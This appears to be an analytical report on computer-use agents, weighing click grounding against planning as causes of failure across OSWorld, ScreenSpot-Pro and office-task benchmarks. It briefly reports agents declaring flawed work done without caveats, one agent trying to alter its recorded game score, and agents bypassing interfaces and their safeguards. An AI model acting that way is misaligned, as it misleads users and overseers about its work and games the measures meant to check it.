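The gains were large when a specialised grounder replaced a general-purpose model that was poor at clicking, and small when it replaced another specialised grounder. GTA1-7B scores about 11 points higher than JEDI-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro and 14 points higher on OSWorld-G. Switching from JEDI to GTA1 added only 2 points to o3's task success, and with a 50-step limit GTA1 was 2 points behind JEDI.

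At that stage, a better planner helped more. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 while keeping GTA1 raised task success from 53.1% to 63.4% and cut failures by 22%.

A better planner also seems to gain more from a better grounder. With a limit of 15 steps, adding JEDI-7B raised o3's score from 9.1% to 42.4% and GPT-4o's from 5.0% to 22.7%. The GPT-4o results come from the original OSWorld, so the comparison is rough, but accurate clicks plausibly help more when the plan is good.

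In Bu and colleagues' test of GPT 5.1, adding JEDI-7B barely changed how often the planner noticed its earlier errors, so the gain apparently came from carrying out decisions better rather than from judging the situation better. At an error depth of 5, the agent completed 29.1% of tasks with JEDI-7B and 11.2% without it.

### What else changes in a swap

These experiments change both the grounder and the model's output format. GPT 5.1 has to write coordinates when it works alone, but with JEDI-7B it describes the target in words, which general-purpose models do well. Some of the gain may come from avoiding a format that the model handles badly. The GUI-Lens study showed that the wrong format alone can make a capable model miss almost every target, so a different prompt might have helped as much as a new grounder.

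The grounder can also correct the planner. If GPT-4V described an element vaguely, a person could guess the sensible target from knowing how websites work, so the 51.1% might include a few tasks that succeeded only because the person guessed correctly. A trained grounder can do this too, to a lesser extent.

Step limits also matter, because every missed click uses up at least one extra step. Xie and colleagues' headline comparison, from 5% to 27%, also involves a change in the limit. JEDI-7B and GPT-4o reached 27% in runs of up to 100 steps and 22.7% in runs of up to 15.

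Fu and colleagues used GUI-Lens in an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent completed 86.8% of the tasks in three parts of OSWorld (the Chrome browser, work across several applications, and system settings), while Pointer Agent, another system built on Opus 4.7, completed 78.6%. Fu and colleagues don't report how their agent does when Opus 4.7 clicks directly, so the 8-point difference could come from the instructions, the planning or any other part of the system rather than from GUI-Lens.

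Better grounding is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Opus 4.7 could accept the 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshots at full size, so GUI-Lens had no lost detail to restore. On OSWorld-G, where screenshots are no larger than this, GUI-Lens raised MiniMax-M3.1's accuracy by only 1.5 points, because the model already hit 81.8% of the targets without it.

### Audits of failed tasks

Another approach is to look for the cause of each failed attempt. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two people examined 204 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks, 144 of them by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and traced each failure to the earliest step that introduced the error. They recorded a grounding or interaction error if the agent had decided what to do but used the wrong target or the wrong kind of movement.

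Errors in reasoning or control, such as forgetting a condition or wrongly believing that a step was finished, caused 110 of the 204 failed attempts (54%). The other 94 include grounding errors, misread screens, technical faults and miscellaneous cases, so grounding caused fewer than half of the failures. The annotators agreed on the general category in 94.6% of cases before discussing them.

The team also let Claude retry its 144 failures from just before the decisive error. It completed 13.9% of them when it had only its history, and 31.9% when it received a person's diagnosis and suggested correction. Written advice doesn't make a screenshot clearer, so most of the extra successes probably came from better decisions, although a correction can also tell the agent which control to use.

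An audit of phone tasks found even fewer misplaced clicks. *ElderBench* (2026) tests agents on requests from older adults. It examines all 63 failures of AutoGLM, an agent that completed about half of 130 live tasks. Only two failures (3.2%) came from visual or action errors. In 36 cases (57.1%), the agent misunderstood what the user wanted or the limits of what it could do, and in 21 (33.3%) it planned badly or lost track of its progress. Misunderstandings probably make up a larger share of failures here than in most tests, because many of the requests were vague.

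These audits agree with the grounder-swap results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and AutoGLM could already operate an interface fairly well, whereas o3 and GPT 5.1 improved sharply when another model placed their clicks. Audits of failures leave out misclicks that the agent corrected, so they understate how often agents misclick.

### How often clicks make progress

OSWorld-Pro, the September 2026 benchmark that divides tasks into subgoals, can also be used to compare models' clicks during long tasks. Annotators added more than 67,000 labels to recorded attempts, marking which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether it made progress. Dong's team used these labels to choose a language model as a judge, then had it score 14 models.

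A task counts as complete only if the agent achieves every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%. The tasks are harder than OSWorld's partly because they involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34.

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves that made progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
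| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 57.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 32.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

These figures measure progress, so they mix grounding with planning, because a perfectly placed click on the wrong button makes no progress. The judge was also noticeably worse than people at recognising progress, so small differences in the figures mean little.

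Good clicks aren't enough to complete tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B's clicks made progress almost as often as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but Luna completed more than twice as many tasks. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the share of clicks that made progress rose by 6 points and the share of drags by 33, but task completion rose by only one point. Opus 4.7 may have made up for its failed drags by retrying or using the keyboard, since it needed 99 steps per task compared with 67 for Opus 4.8.

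Misplaced clicks are still a serious problem for some models. Dong's team found that MiniMax M3 often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window, while Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely did. But MiniMax M3 completes 75.2% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, so it can hardly be missing most of its clicks there.

Unfamiliar software may be one reason for the difference. MiniMax M3 completed 40.2% of OSWorld-Pro's tasks with rare applications, but only 10.1% of those on other versions of Linux and desktop designs. Clicks could also miss if the model's coordinate system doesn't match the one the testing software uses, and the published results don't rule that out.

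### Office work from screenshots alone

The strongest evidence that grounding is no longer the main problem for the best models comes from *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw the documents only as screenshots and worked with clicks and keystrokes, without access to the files or the accessibility tree. A program then checked each saved file item by item and gave partial credit.

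GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Artificial Analysis also examined where seven of the models lost points. Five, including Terra, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points, depending on the model.

The leading models lost most of their points on two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. These models can evidently click the right spreadsheet cell reliably, but they can still copy the wrong value into it.

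The agents rarely reported such mistakes. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Repeating the task doesn't reliably reveal the mistakes either, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

The result covers only Office software, which is probably well represented in training data. Keyboard shortcuts can also replace some of the clicks. Losing no points doesn't mean that every click hit its target, either. The program checked only the final file, so an agent that missed a cell and tried again could still get full marks.

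### Do agents succeed by avoiding the interface?

High scores on computer tasks may be poor evidence of clicking ability if agents find ways to avoid clicking. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* made this objection in July 2026. The company is developing a separate model for operating interfaces, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but its examples are specific. To book a hotel suite in OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found the address where the booking form sends its data, and sent the reservation there directly. In a game, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change its recorded score instead of playing.

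Steelman Labs says that agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but gives no count. The claim is plausible, since agents used terminal commands almost as often as clicks in that benchmark. The company's main evidence of failure, a best completion rate of 20.6%, is out of date. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, and AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5's partial score in the run where it completed 31.4% of tasks was 68.3%, so the scores of around 70% reported in August were almost certainly partial scores too.

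Higher scores don't rule out the objection, because agents could have achieved them with the same shortcuts. Results from agents without code tools are more useful. In August 2026, the best such score on OSWorld-Verified was 86.0%, by Claude Fable 5, which received only screenshots. The system that held the overall record of 90.2% could also run code. But an agent without a code tool can still open a terminal on the desktop and type commands, so even some of the successes behind the 86.0% may depend on shortcuts.

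The Artificial Analysis test gave agents much less room to avoid clicking. They worked in a browser and could change the documents only through Office itself, yet the best models scored 98%. At least for office work, these models are able to click, even if they avoid it when they have other options.

They may avoid it because code is cheaper. Artificial Analysis repeated the same tasks with code-execution tools instead of the browser, and the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a set of longer banking tasks, code reduced Terra's costs by about 80%. The higher scores make sense if most errors come from misreading, because code takes the values directly from the file.

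Steelman Labs argues the opposite, that clicking a button should take less work than figuring out how a website functions internally. Both can be true, depending on the task. Spreadsheets use a standard file format that models can edit with a few lines of code. On an unfamiliar website, an agent using code first has to find out how the site handles a booking, which can take far more work than filling in the form.

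An agent that bypasses the interface may also skip its safeguards, such as a booking form's date check or confirmation step. Mistakes in code can be harder to see, too. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) examined failed OSWorld tasks in which the agent had followed a program written in advance. In 6 of the 16 failures that the paper's automatic judge assessed correctly, the error happened inside a script and never appeared on the screen, so a user watching the agent could not have noticed it.

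### Where misplaced clicks still matter

The share of failures that comes from grounding depends first on the model. For general-purpose models that clicked badly, such as o3 and GPT 5.1, adding a separate grounder removed roughly 35% to 40% of failures. Replacing a competent grounder with a better one removed only 4% to 7%. All the planners in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier. For the best models of late 2026, the share is close to zero in common office software, where misreading is the larger problem. Some smaller models, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, also click well enough that planning probably limits them more than grounding does.

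Grounding errors also vary with the type of software. *OS-Omni* (November 2026), a benchmark of long tasks on several platforms, finds that agents working from screenshots still select neighbouring buttons, wrong cells and hidden tabs, especially in dense office files, diagrams, phone settings and tools that display network traffic. The paper doesn't report how often these errors cause a task to fail.

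Professional software with tiny controls is probably where grounding still matters most for strong models. GPT-6 Astra misses 7.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro when it answers directly. If a task required ten clicks on targets like these, and misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be:

1 − 0.927¹⁰ = 53%

Far fewer than half of real tasks would fail, because they mix tiny targets with easy ones and an agent can zoom in or try again. But in a design program, a missed click may move an object by a few pixels without any visible sign of an error.

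Moving targets, like the drifting pop-up in OSWorld 2.0, are a separate problem. Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require quick reactions and pointer control. People complete more than 95% of them, while models do much worse. A better grounder won't solve this if the agent still takes several seconds to act.

Developers can measure grounding's share of failures in their own software by repeating the 2024 experiment on a small scale. They would rerun a few dozen failed tasks with the same planner and have a person make each click exactly as the planner describes it. They would also need to rerun them without the person, since some will succeed on a second attempt anyway. If only a few more tasks succeed with the person than without, a better grounder won't help much.
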